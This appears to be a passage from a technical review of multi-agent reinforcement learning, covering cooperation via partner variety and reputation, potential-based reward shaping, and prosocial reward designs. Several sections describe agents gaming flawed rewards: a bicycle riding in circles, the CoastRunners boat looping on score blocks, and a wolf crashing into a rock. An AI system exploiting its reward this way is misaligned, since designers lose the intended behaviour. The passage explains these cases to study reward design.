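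Merrill and McAvoy (2025), in *Population-based learning in simple stochastic games*, found that shuffling partners can help learners cooperate. They trained 50 agents, each adjusting its strategy to increase its own reward. An agent chose its move based on what both players had done in the previous round. In one condition, every agent kept the same partner throughout. In the other, they re-paired the agents at random after each update. Each pair still played a repeated game, so an agent could react to its current partner.

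They compared the two conditions in four games, with ten runs of each:

| Game | Same partner throughout | New partners after each update |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Defection almost at once | Early defection, then recovery of cooperation |
| Coin game, in which taking the other's coin harms them | Early defection, no recovery | Recovery to higher rewards |
| Donation game where moderate giving is best for the group | Early defection, no recovery | Moderate giving |
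| Prisoner's Dilemma where mutual defection ruins the environment | Cooperation about two-thirds of the time | Full cooperation |

Merrill and McAvoy think a variety of partners makes the difference. An agent with one partner adapts to that partner, and each can quickly lead the other to defect. An agent with many partners has to do well against a range of strategies. Some of these are forgiving, meaning they keep cooperating for a while after a defection, which gives selfish learners a chance to return to cooperation.

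Their other tests fit this explanation. Very small populations usually ended in defection, while populations of about ten began to cooperate consistently. The starting strategies also had to behave differently enough from one another. When the researchers used neural networks, agents that began with varied and fairly extreme strategies reliably recovered cooperation, but agents that began with more uniform mixtures of moves often didn't.

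Changing partners is not enough by itself to produce cooperation. Earlier studies found that random partners led to widespread defection, but their agents played only one round with each partner, so they couldn't respond to a partner's defection or reward its cooperation. Merrill and McAvoy suggest this as one reason for the conflicting results, along with the use of Q-learning and too little training.

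*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to reach cooperation. Agents played 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, half of them against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. On average over ten runs, the agents learned to cooperate with other learners, and this held for two training methods. When the researchers revealed the partner's identity or removed the fixed strategies from training, the agents learned to defect.

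Weis and colleagues traced the result through three experiments:

1. An agent trained against random fixed strategies learned to work out its partner's strategy during a game and adapt to it.
2. A second agent, trained against a frozen copy of the first, exploited this flexibility. It made cooperation the first agent's best reply while keeping more of the reward for itself.
3. When two such exploiters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both became more cooperative.

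Although the agents never acquired any concern for their partners, they cooperated because each had learned to pressure the other and neither could get away with exploitation.

### Reputation

In a large population, an agent may never meet the same partner twice. It can still have a reason to cooperate if future partners know how it behaved. Helping costs $c$ now, and a good reputation brings a benefit of $b$ one round later, provided that the next partner sees it. If the chance of that is $q$, helping pays when

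$$\gamma q b > c$$

Geng and colleagues derive this for *image scoring*, a rule that rates agents as good when they cooperate and bad when they defect. If $b=3$, $c=1$ and partners see an agent's reputation half the time, γ has to be above 2/3.

*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which Q-learners could see reputations but began to cooperate only when the researchers added agents with fixed strategies or gave the learners a bonus.

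Chiva Gil (2026), in *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, got better results without either. In his simulations, 500 Q-learners met random partners for one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma at a time. Each agent saw its own reputation and its partner's, and a central rule updated the reputations after every round. He compared five rules, which differ in the behaviour they rate as good:

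| Rule | Cooperating with a good partner | Cooperating with a bad partner | Defecting on a good partner | Defecting on a bad partner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good | Cooperation |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | Bad | Good | Cooperation |
| Image scoring | Good | Good | Bad | Bad | Defection |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad | Defection |
| All bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad | Defection |

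Both successful rules let an agent refuse to help a partner with a bad reputation without losing its own good reputation. Under image scoring and shunning, an agent that punishes a defector gets a bad reputation. Geng and colleagues found that image scoring could support cooperation, but in their analysis agents always defected against partners with a bad reputation and only had to learn how to treat those with a good one. Chiva Gil's agents had to learn how to treat both kinds of partner.

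Even under the successful rules, cooperation had a tipping point. At first, agents that always defected competed with agents that cooperated only with good partners. Once enough agents had adopted the second strategy, the rest soon followed. The tipping point was lower under stern judging than under simple standing. The learning algorithm also affected whether the population reached the tipping point, which may help explain why the 2021 study had different results.

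*Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) drops the strong assumption that a central authority sees every move and rates it correctly. Instead, ten agents learned how to rate one another from their own rewards and their neighbours' opinions. In a donation game where giving reduced the donor's reward by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 0.5, these agents came to cooperate, while ordinary policy-gradient agents without reputations converged to defection. Cooperation disappeared when agents could no longer use their own experience of a partner to rate that partner. Training also nudged each agent's ratings towards its neighbours' average, which gave the agents some help in agreeing on a standard. In a version of the coin game played on a grid, where cooperating takes more than one move, the improvement was only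 moderate.

Song and colleagues also placed one of their agents among nine others with fixed strategies. Two of the nine cooperated regardless of anyone's reputation. The agent cooperated a little less with those two than with the partners that would have withheld help, but it did not always defect on them, which would have damaged its reputation with the rest.

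## What does reward shaping change, and how does it go wrong?

Two hunters who settle for hare could have earned more under the existing rewards, and so could an agent that settles for a rush. Designers often respond with *reward shaping*, which adds rewards to guide the learner towards better behaviour. Some of these rewards leave the task unchanged, but others lead the learner to solve a different task from the original one.

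### The circling bicycle

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). On each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading away.

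Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward gives +2 and a step back gives −1, so going forward and back again gives a total of +1. With no discounting and no time limit, an agent that moves back and forth for long enough will collect more reward than it could by reaching the goal.

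The obvious fix is to make the penalty for riding away from the goal equal to the reward for riding towards it. Done carefully, this works in every environment.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the paper behind Klassen's slides, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the original reward plus

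$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem shows that adding the extra reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any choice of potential.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose an episode passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, and let $U$ be its return without shaping. With shaping, the return is

$$U_\Phi = U + \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\bigl[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr] = U + \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

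The agent gains the potential of each state in between when it arrives and loses it when it leaves. Both amounts carry the same discount, so they cancel, and the sum collapses like a telescope. If the end state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't influence its starting state, so every policy loses the same amount and their order stays the same. (If the task never ends and γ is below 1, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ shrinks to nothing as long as the potentials are bounded.)

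The same argument applies from any state, so shaping lowers $Q(s,a)$ by $\Phi(s)$ for every action. Klassen notes that this holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal after shaping.

Ng and colleagues also proved that if an extra reward doesn't have this form, there is some environment in which it makes a worse policy look best. A designer who knows nothing about the environment therefore has no other safe choice, except multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number. More changes can be safe when the environment is known, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in each task. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple case for tasks that never end: an extra reward is harmless if its average over the possible next states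 is the same for every state and action.

### A loop that pays

Suppose the agent walks from $s_0$ through $s_1$ and $s_2$ to a goal, with γ = 0.9. The four states have potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 0.

| Move | Shaping reward | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0 \to s_1$ | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| $s_1 \to s_2$ | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| $s_2 \to$ goal | 0.9 × 0 − 2 = −2 | 0.81 | −1.62 |

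The contributions add up to zero. The agent gets encouragement on the way and pays it all back on the last step.

Taking a detour doesn't increase the agent's total discounted shaping reward. An agent at $s_2$ that finishes at once receives a shaping reward of −2. If it first goes back to $s_1$ and returns, it receives −1.1, 0.8 and −2, which also sum to −2 after discounting.

Now replace the potential with a plain bonus of 1 for each entry to $s_2$, and let finishing pay 3. An agent at $s_2$ can finish for 3, or it can step back to $s_1$ and return again and again:

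$$0.9 + 0.9^3 + 0.9^5 + \dots = \frac{0.9}{1-0.81} \approx 4.7$$

The best policy is never to finish. The designer could fix this case by raising the final reward above 4.7, but at γ = 0.99 it would have to be above 49. Raising the discount factor made the patient plan more attractive than the rush, but it also makes an endless loop more attractive.

The γ in the shaping reward must match the agent's discount factor, or a similar problem can arise. Suppose finishing gives a reward of only 1, the agent can also stand still, and the designer omits γ, using $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ as the shaping reward. At $s_2$, finishing then gives 1 − 2 = −1 and standing still gives 0, so the agent stands still forever. Under the correct formula, each step spent standing still at $s_2$ gives −0.2, for a discounted total of −2 if the agent never leaves. Finishing still gives −1, so it is better by 1, as it was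 before shaping.

### Why the end state needs a potential of zero

If the end state's potential isn't zero, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ remains in the proof. The agent's actions affect where an episode ends, so this term can change which policy is best.

Grześ gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of zero, the shaped reward is $1000\gamma$ for entering the first and $100 + 10\gamma$ for entering the second. The agent therefore prefers the state with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

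In a win-or-lose game, a designer could easily make this mistake by using the agent's material lead as the potential and forgetting to reset it to zero when the game ends. A win with a lead of 0.5 would then earn up to 1.5, while a narrow win would earn only a little over 1. This would give the agent a reason to risk a safe narrow win to try for a larger one, which a win-or-lose reward is supposed to prevent.

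The designer has to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, even if a time limit cuts it off mid-task. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Withholding the shaping reward on the last step, as Grześ had earlier suggested, doesn't work, because the potential of the second-to-last state then remains in the return instead.

The end state's potential can be nonzero when there is no discounting. Grześ shows that all the goal states can then share any constant potential, because it adds the same amount to every episode's total reward. This is why Klassen's slides can give the bicycle's goal a potential of 9.

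### Speed and route

Potential-based shaping can't improve the best policy, but it can make that policy much easier to find. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning methods, an agent with shaping makes the same updates as an agent without shaping whose value estimates start at the potentials. Shaping therefore acts like an initial guess about which states are good. An accurate guess speeds up learning, and experience can correct a bad one, though that takes time.

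The ideal potential is the true value of each state under the best policy. The original and shaping rewards then add up to zero on average for the best action and to less than zero for any worse one. The agent could judge each move immediately instead of waiting for the result of the game. A designer who knew these values wouldn't need to train an agent, so in practice the potential has to be an approximation.

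Ng and colleagues used approximate values as potentials in a grid world where each move gave a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction with probability 0.8, or in a random direction otherwise. They estimated a square's value as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. In a harder version, the agent had to pick up numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. Potentials like these substantially reduced learning time. The flag potential rewards subgoals, much as a plain bonus would, but it depends on how many flags the agent already has, so the agent can't earn the reward twice by walking over the same square.

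Grześ describes a case in which most of the potential has no effect. R-max is an algorithm that builds a model of its environment and plans exactly within it. It explores because it assumes that anything it hasn't tried often enough leads to the best possible reward. Potentials on familiar states don't change its behaviour, because its plan is the same with or without them. Shaping can only help R-max explore, by using potentials on unfamiliar states to influence which one the agent tries first.

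A real learner may stop well short of the best policy, which is why shaping could still change how the Generals.io agent played.

### What the original reward leaves out

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so it can't give an agent a lasting incentive to avoid harming other people. Suppose the reward is only for winning, and the designer tries to protect the neighbours' harvests by setting the potential to the negative of the number of harvests ruined. The optimal policies are still those that are optimal for winning alone, even if they ruin harvests.

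At γ = 0.9, an agent that ruins 50 harvests in one step receives a reward of −45 for that step. On each later step, the potential stays at −50 and the agent receives 0.9 × (−50) + 50 = 5. When the game ends, the potential returns to zero and the agent receives 50. After discounting, these later rewards exactly cancel the initial −45, so a perfect learner would ignore the harvests just as it did before.

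The −45 might lead a learner that is still exploring to settle on a harmless strategy. But if the harmful strategy wins more often, further training favors switching back to it. A designer who wants the agent to take the harvests into account has to change what it maximizes, which means deliberately giving up the theorem's guarantee.

### Shaping with several learners

The theorem also holds for games with several agents, with Nash equilibria in place of optimal policies. If the other agents' strategies are fixed, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of all that agent's policies, so its best replies don't change. Therefore, if no agent could gain by changing its strategy alone before shaping, none can afterwards. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proves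 this by telescoping the sum of the shaping rewards. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) gives a different proof, in which each player has a separate potential that is zero at the end states. It also proves the converse, that extra rewards of any other form can change the equilibria in some games.

Keeping the equilibria the same doesn't determine which one the agents will learn. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with a coordination game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe option worth 9 and a risky one. If it chooses the risky one, each agent then picks one of two actions, and they get 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. If they match with probability $p$, the risky option is worth $20p - 10$, which is better than 9 only when $p$ is above 95%, so the best outcome needs a reliable partner, as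 in the Stag Hunt. Matching and playing safe are both equilibria, but mismatching isn't, since the first agent could switch to the safe option.

They ran pairs of Q-learners 100 times under each of four rewards:

| Extra reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | Matching in 72% of runs, otherwise the safe option |
| Potential that favours matching | Matching in 100% of runs |
| Potential that favours mismatching | The safe option |
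| Plain bonuses that favour mismatching | Mismatching |

The good potential also worked quickly. After 2,000 episodes, agents shaped with it were already more likely to match than unshaped agents ever became. The bad potential led agents to give up on matching and settle on the safe option after about 10,000 episodes, while unshaped agents took 29,000 to settle on anything. But the bad potential couldn't make agents mismatch permanently.

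The plain bonuses created an equilibrium that wasn't in the original game. They gave 10 for taking the risk and 30 for mismatching, so a mismatch earned 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 in total, while matching earned 20 and playing safe earned 9. All the agents also got 5 for entering the starting state, which made no difference.

Grześ points out that a poorly chosen potential can do the same. If the game stops as soon as the agents mismatch, and that state has a large enough potential, mismatching becomes an equilibrium. Devlin and Kudenko's proof covers endless play and doesn't address this case. Their experiment avoided the problem because the agents made a third move in each episode, so they left the mismatch state and lost its potential.

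This limits what shaping can do about selfish behaviour. In a Stag Hunt that takes several steps, a potential that rises as the hunters approach the stag could lead them to hunt stag instead of hare, because hunting stag together is already an equilibrium. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium, and no potential can make it one. Cooperation can be stable when the game is repeated, however. Devlin and Kudenko describe an experiment by Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which shaping one agent's reward led it and an unshaped partner to a joint policy with a higher average reward.

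### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a failure much like the bicycle's. The company had trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the player is supposed to finish the course quickly. According to DeepMind (2020), the agent received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks over and over.

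This is the same problem as the $s_2$ loop. The boat earned reward for hitting a block whether or not it had got any further along the course, so it could keep earning reward by circling. A potential based on the boat's position along the course would have added reward for progress and subtracted the same amount for losing it, so circling would have earned nothing extra.

OpenAI describes the failure as a misspecified reward function, and DeepMind describes it as shaping that wasn't potential-based. The two descriptions are compatible. According to DeepMind, the reward for hitting the blocks changed the optimal policy. The agent was therefore doing what it was rewarded for, and a better learning algorithm would probably have learned to circle sooner.

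### Penalties for taking time

Designers often give an agent a small penalty for every step to discourage it from wasting time. Sometimes the penalty defines the task, as on Ng and colleagues' grid, where a penalty of 1 per step means the agent should reach the goal as fast as it can. But adding the same kind of penalty to a win-or-lose reward changes which strategy is best.

Take the rush that wins 70% of games in 20 steps and the patient plan that wins 90% in 100 steps. With no discounting and a penalty of $c$ per step, they are worth

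$$0.7 - 20c \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9 - 100c$$

The rush is better when the per-step penalty $c$ is above 0.0025. If a designer sets γ to 1 so that the agent has no reason to hurry, then adds a penalty of 0.003 per step to tidy up its play, the agent will again do better by rushing. If all games last equally long, the penalty is the same for every strategy and doesn't affect which one is best.

A step penalty can look like potential-based shaping. If every state has a potential of 10 and γ is 0.99, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 10 − 10 = −0.1 on each step. But the end state needs a potential of zero, so the shaping reward on the last step is −10, which cancels the advantage of finishing early. A plain time penalty makes agents hurry because it lacks this final penalty.

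A time penalty encourages an agent to end the episode quickly, even with a bad outcome, whereas discounting can lead a losing agent to put off its defeat.

ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, a newsletter issue that translates a Chinese news article, describes a case of this kind with a simulated wolf. The wolf gained 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 point and died if it ran into a rock, and lost 0.1 points for each second of delay. Over the first 20,000 training iterations, it got worse and worse at catching sheep because it had learned to run into the rock, which lost fewer points than chasing. The evidence is a news article that quotes one of the designers, known as Sdust, so it deserves less weight than a published experiment, but the arithmetic is plausible. Ten seconds of unsuccessful chasing loses as many points as hitting the rock. If a chase takes 20 seconds and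 succeeds with probability $p$, its expected score is $10p - 2$. Crashing immediately scores −1, so a wolf that catches a sheep in fewer than one chase in ten does better to crash.

The wolf's problem was different from the boat's, because crashing wasn't the best policy under the wolf's reward. A wolf that succeeded in half of its 20-second chases would average 3 points, far more than it could get by crashing. The wolf settled on crashing because it was still a poor hunter, and always heading for the rock gave it no practice at hunting. More exploration, or no time penalty until it had learned to hunt, might have solved the wolf's problem, but neither would have helped the boat.

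### Fading out the extra reward

Another approach is to use extra rewards of any form at first and remove them before training ends. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, did this with simulated bodies that competed in games such as sumo wrestling. A body that can't yet stand or walk learns little from losing match after match. The researchers therefore began with a dense reward for basic movement and gradually replaced it with a reward for the result:

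$$r_t = \alpha_t\, s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbf{1}[t=T]\,R$$

Here $s_t$ is the dense reward at step $t$, $R$ is the reward for winning or losing, and $\mathbf{1}[t=T]$ is 1 on the last step and 0 on all others. The weight $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to 0 during training, which is called *annealing*, so by the end the reward depends only on the result.

The earlier loop shows why the weight α has to keep falling. At γ = 0.9, looping is worth about $4.7\alpha$ and finishing is worth $3(1-\alpha)$, so the best policy is to loop until α drops below about 0.39 and to finish after that. If the designer stopped lowering α at 0.5, looping would be worth about 2.4 and finishing 1.5, so even a perfect learner would loop forever.

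Annealing guarantees that the final reward is the intended one, but the agent still has to learn from it. By the time α reaches 0.39, an agent may have looped through so many episodes that it almost never tries the last step, which would leave it as stuck as the agent that never got past its rush. If the dense reward fades too quickly, the agent loses its guidance before it is good enough to win. The right pace depends on how fast the agent learns, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

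AlphaCNOT, the quantum-circuit system described earlier, switched in a single step from a reward for closeness to a reward of 0 or 1. The drones trained only on progress towards the next gate never made such a switch. The shaping theorem doesn't apply to them, because it covers only rewards added to the original one, and progress was their whole reward.

### Potentials that change during training

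A potential written before training can't include anything the agent discovers later, so researchers have looked for ways to update it as the agent learns. Some had argued that the agent's policy couldn't settle until the potential did. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, prove that this is wrong if the designer keeps to one rule. The potential the agent loses on leaving a state has to be the one the state had when the agent arrived:

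$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',t') - \Phi(s,t)$$

where $t$ is the time the agent reached $s$ and $t'$ the time it reached $s'$. The sum then telescopes as before. Without the rule, an agent could profit from the updates. Suppose there is no discounting, and an agent enters a state when its potential is 10. If the potential then drops to 4 and the agent loses only 4 on leaving, it keeps 6 points for nothing.

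To test this, they trained an agent in a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. Each step gave a reward of -1, and reaching the goal gave 100. In one version, every state the agent entered got a new random potential between 0 and 50. In another, the random potential could be higher the further the agent was from the goal, which tended to lead it the wrong way. The potentials kept changing, yet the agent learned the 41-step route in both versions. It took longer than an agent without shaping because the potentials gave it no useful information.

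More surprisingly, random potentials helped agents learn to match in the coordination game. The safe option was now worth 5, so the agents needed to match only 75% of the time for the risk to be worthwhile. Unshaped pairs still learned to match in fewer than 10% of runs. Pairs with random potentials did so more often, even when the potentials favoured mismatching, and no pair settled on mismatching. Devlin and Kudenko attribute the improvement to the change in exploration. The potentials contained no useful advice, so shaping may help just by disturbing the agents' early habits, and an improvement doesn't prove that the designer's hints were good.

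Wiewiora's result doesn't extend to potentials that change during training, because an agent's starting estimates can't include later changes to the potential. Changing potentials can therefore keep influencing an agent's search throughout training.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods for generating shaping signals automatically. Some fade a bonus on a fixed schedule or use the agent's value estimates as the potential. Others reward novelty, learn from demonstrations or live human feedback, or take the extra reward from a large pretrained model. The paper separates methods that add to the original reward from methods that replace it. This distinction matters because the shaping theorem doesn't apply when the reward is replaced.

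Even when the extra reward has the right form, modern training methods can interfere with it. Many agents store past experience in a *replay buffer* and learn from it repeatedly. If the potential has changed since then, the buffer may contain a bonus for entering a state under the old potential and a penalty for leaving it under the new one, and the two won't cancel. Reward normalization, which rescales rewards during training, causes the same problem if the scale changes between entering the state and leaving it. Bahrpeyma sets out the conditions under which the guarantees hold with these methods, but finds that researchers still don't know how quickly a shaping signal can change before learning becomes unstable.

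## Which reward designs make agents take account of others?

The designs in this section change the agent's goal, unlike potential-based shaping. The most direct change is to reward the agent for what others receive. Other designs reduce its reward when results are unequal, when it does harm, or when it behaves in ways people wouldn't.

### Team spirit

OpenAI Five played Dota 2 as a team of five heroes, each with its own reward for things like gold and kills. A hero that maximized only that reward might take gold that a teammate could use better. dfarhi, in *Dota Reward Function*, a description of the system's reward posted on GitHub in 2018, gives the remedy, called "team spirit". Each hero received a mixture of its own reward, $r_i$, and the team's average, $\bar r$:

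$$r_i' = \tau\,\bar r + (1-\tau)\,r_i$$

OpenAI raised the team spirit, $\tau$, from 0.2 to 0.97 during training. The team average includes a fifth of the hero's own reward, so at first a hero kept 84% of what it earned and each teammate got 4%. By the end it kept 22.4% and each teammate got 19.4%. Early on, giving up one unit of reward was worthwhile for a hero only if it brought a teammate more than 21 units. By the end, 1.2 units was enough. OpenAI started low because heroes learn more easily which actions earn reward when they are rewarded mainly for their own actions.

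The system also subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so the ten heroes' rewards always added up to zero. Otherwise, both teams might have earned more by leaving each other alone to collect gold than by fighting. The subtraction also meant that the designers did not have to write separate rewards for defence. When attackers earned a reward for destroying a tower, the defenders' rewards fell, so the defenders benefited from protecting it.

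At the end of training, a hero's reward gave each teammate's individual reward a weight of about 0.19 and each opponent's a weight of −0.2, so the hero had almost as much reason to help a teammate as to hurt an opponent.

### The Stag Hunt with a shared reward

Heroes on one team win or lose together. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied agents with separate interests. They gave an agent a weight $\alpha$ on its partner's reward:

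$$U_i = (1-\alpha)R_i + \alpha R_j$$

An agent with $\alpha = 0$ is selfish, and one with $\alpha = 1/2$ counts both rewards equally.

In the earlier Stag Hunt (4 each for hunting stag together, 0 for hunting it alone, 3 for hare), the threshold for a selfish agent was 75%. With equal weights, the agent's payoffs become:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hunts stag | 4 | 1.5 |
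| Agent hunts hare | 1.5 | 3 |

If the partner hunts stag with probability $p$, stag is worth $4p + 1.5(1-p)$ and hare is worth $1.5p + 3(1-p)$. The two are equal at $p = 0.375$, half the previous threshold. Hunting stag alone is less bad because the partner still gets its hare, and hunting hare while the partner hunts stag is less attractive because it leaves the partner with nothing.

With the payoff letters used earlier, the general threshold is

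$$p^* = \frac{(P-S) - \alpha(T-S)}{(R-T)+(P-S)}$$

Two learners that start by choosing at random will now learn to hunt stag. If their starting probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, both start above the threshold in 39% of cases, up from 6%, and both start below it in 14%, down from 56%.

Hunting hare is still an equilibrium. Two hare hunters earn 6 between them, and if one switches to stag, the total drops to 3. Even agents that care only about the total can get stuck hunting hare.

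The Prisoner's Dilemma changes more. With the payoffs in the earlier table, the pair earns a total of 6 if both cooperate, 4 if one does and 2 if neither does. If each agent's reward is this total, cooperating raises it by 2 whatever the partner does, so the dilemma disappears. Any $\alpha$ above 1/4 makes cooperation the better choice, so the weights don't need to be equal.

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of policy-gradient learners on a similar Stag Hunt, with 100 pairs in each condition. Pairs of prosocial agents hunted stag more often than selfish pairs. Making only one agent prosocial also helped, because that agent would hunt stag with a less reliable partner, which gave the selfish agent a partner to hunt with.

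The same pattern appeared in three games on a grid. In one, a young plant gave 1 point to whoever picked it, while a mature plant gave 2 points to both agents, so each had to trust the other to wait. The effect was weakest in the grid version of the Stag Hunt. In all three games, making one agent prosocial also increased the reward that agent collected for itself.

An agent can give its partner's reward too much weight. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it would give up ten apples to get its partner one. Peysakhovich and Lerer mostly kept $\alpha$ at or below 1/2, where an agent sacrifices its own reward only if the total reward goes up.

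### Lazy agents

Sharing rewards makes it harder for an agent to learn what it contributed. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* points out that when one agent does something useful while another gets in the way, the agents can't tell from a single team reward which of them earned it.

Suppose $N$ agents are each trained on the team's average reward. Their individual rewards vary independently and by similar amounts, and one agent's action affects only its own reward. Averaging makes the effect of that action $N$ times smaller, but makes the random variation only $\sqrt N$ times smaller. The agent therefore needs roughly $N$ times as many episodes to detect the effect.

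An agent can also collect its share of the reward while doing nothing, which researchers call the *lazy agent problem*. This can happen even though every agent has the same goal. Once one agent is competent, an agent that is still learning may lower the team's reward by trying to help, so it learns to do nothing. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* cites this problem as a reason not to simply reward every agent for the group's total.

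### Guilt and envy

That paper, by Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, takes a different approach. Each agent keeps its own reward but loses some of it when rewards are unequal. The formula comes from a model of human fairness in economics:

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

The $\alpha$ term penalizes an agent for having less than others, and the $\beta$ term penalizes it for having more. Hughes and colleagues loosely call these envy and guilt. Since agents rarely eat apples at the same time, the comparison uses a running total in which older rewards gradually count for less.

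The researchers got their best results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, which made envy far stronger than guilt. If one agent in a group of five has recently earned 6 and the others 2 each, guilt reduces the leader's reward by 0.2, while envy reduces each of the other agents' rewards by 5.

"Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas" describes experiments with groups of five agents in two games. In one of them, Cleanup, apples stop growing unless some agents leave the orchard to clean polluted water. Selfish agents failed to keep the water clean. In groups of agents with a guilt penalty, which lowers an agent's reward when it earns more than others, two of the five regularly cleaned the water and the group collected far more apples. An envy penalty, which lowers an agent's reward when it earns less than others, didn't help.

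In Harvest, a version of the commons game, the agents had to avoid picking apples too fast. They could fine one another, and each fine took 50 points from the target and 1 from the agent imposing it. Guilt helped only slightly, while envy helped a lot. A single envious agent could fine the others often enough to keep the apples growing, although the group lost a lot of reward to fines.

Different actions help in each game. In Cleanup, a guilty agent can quickly reduce its penalty by cleaning the water, which produces apples for others. Envy gives an agent a reason to fine whoever is ahead. In Harvest that is often someone who has picked too many apples, but in Cleanup fining an agent doesn't clean any water.

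The benefit disappeared when the researchers delayed the guilt or envy penalty. Overpicking does its damage slowly, so a selfish learner has trouble connecting the damage to its cause, but inequality appears almost at once. The penalty therefore helps with credit assignment as well as changing the agent's goal.

Envy can also make agents destructive. In a smaller test, an agent could press a button to remove a richer neighbour's apples without gaining any itself, and envious agents pressed it. Guilty agents had a different button, which they used to hand over their own apples. Both actions make the rewards more equal, so the formula can reward spite as well as generosity.

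### How much concern is enough?

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a target for how rewards should be divided. They borrowed the idea from psychology, where it is called *social value orientation*. The division is expressed as an angle that compares the others' average reward, $\bar r_{-i}$, with the agent's own:

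$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right) \qquad\qquad U_i = r_i - w\,\lvert\theta_{\text{target}} - \theta\rvert$$

The angle is 0° when the agent gets everything, 45° when it gets as much as the others do on average, and 90° when it gets nothing. The weight $w$ sets how much the agent loses by missing its target.

The agents trained in populations of 30, with five playing at a time. They played Cleanup and HarvestPatch. In HarvestPatch, a patch of apples dies when an agent eats its last apple. Every agent had the same target in some populations, while the targets varied around an average in others.

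| Targets | HarvestPatch: total reward | HarvestPatch: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

The uniform altruists (90°) earned the most in HarvestPatch, but a small minority specialized in eating and ate most of the apples, while most agents held back or did the work. This happened because each agent comes closest to its target when the others get all the reward, but some agents have to eat the apples. McKee and colleagues consider this a variant of the lazy agent problem.

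The experiment doesn't establish the paper's claim that the mixed populations did better because they were diverse. The best mixed populations had an average target of 75°, but no uniform population was tested at that target, so the average itself may explain their results. At 45°, the only average tested in both mixed and uniform populations, the difference between the two was small compared with the variation between runs. Among the mixed populations, a wider range of targets slightly raised the typical agent's reward in HarvestPatch when the average target was high, but it had no clear effect in Cleanup. The results are better evidence for giving agents strong but incomplete concern for others than for making populations diverse.

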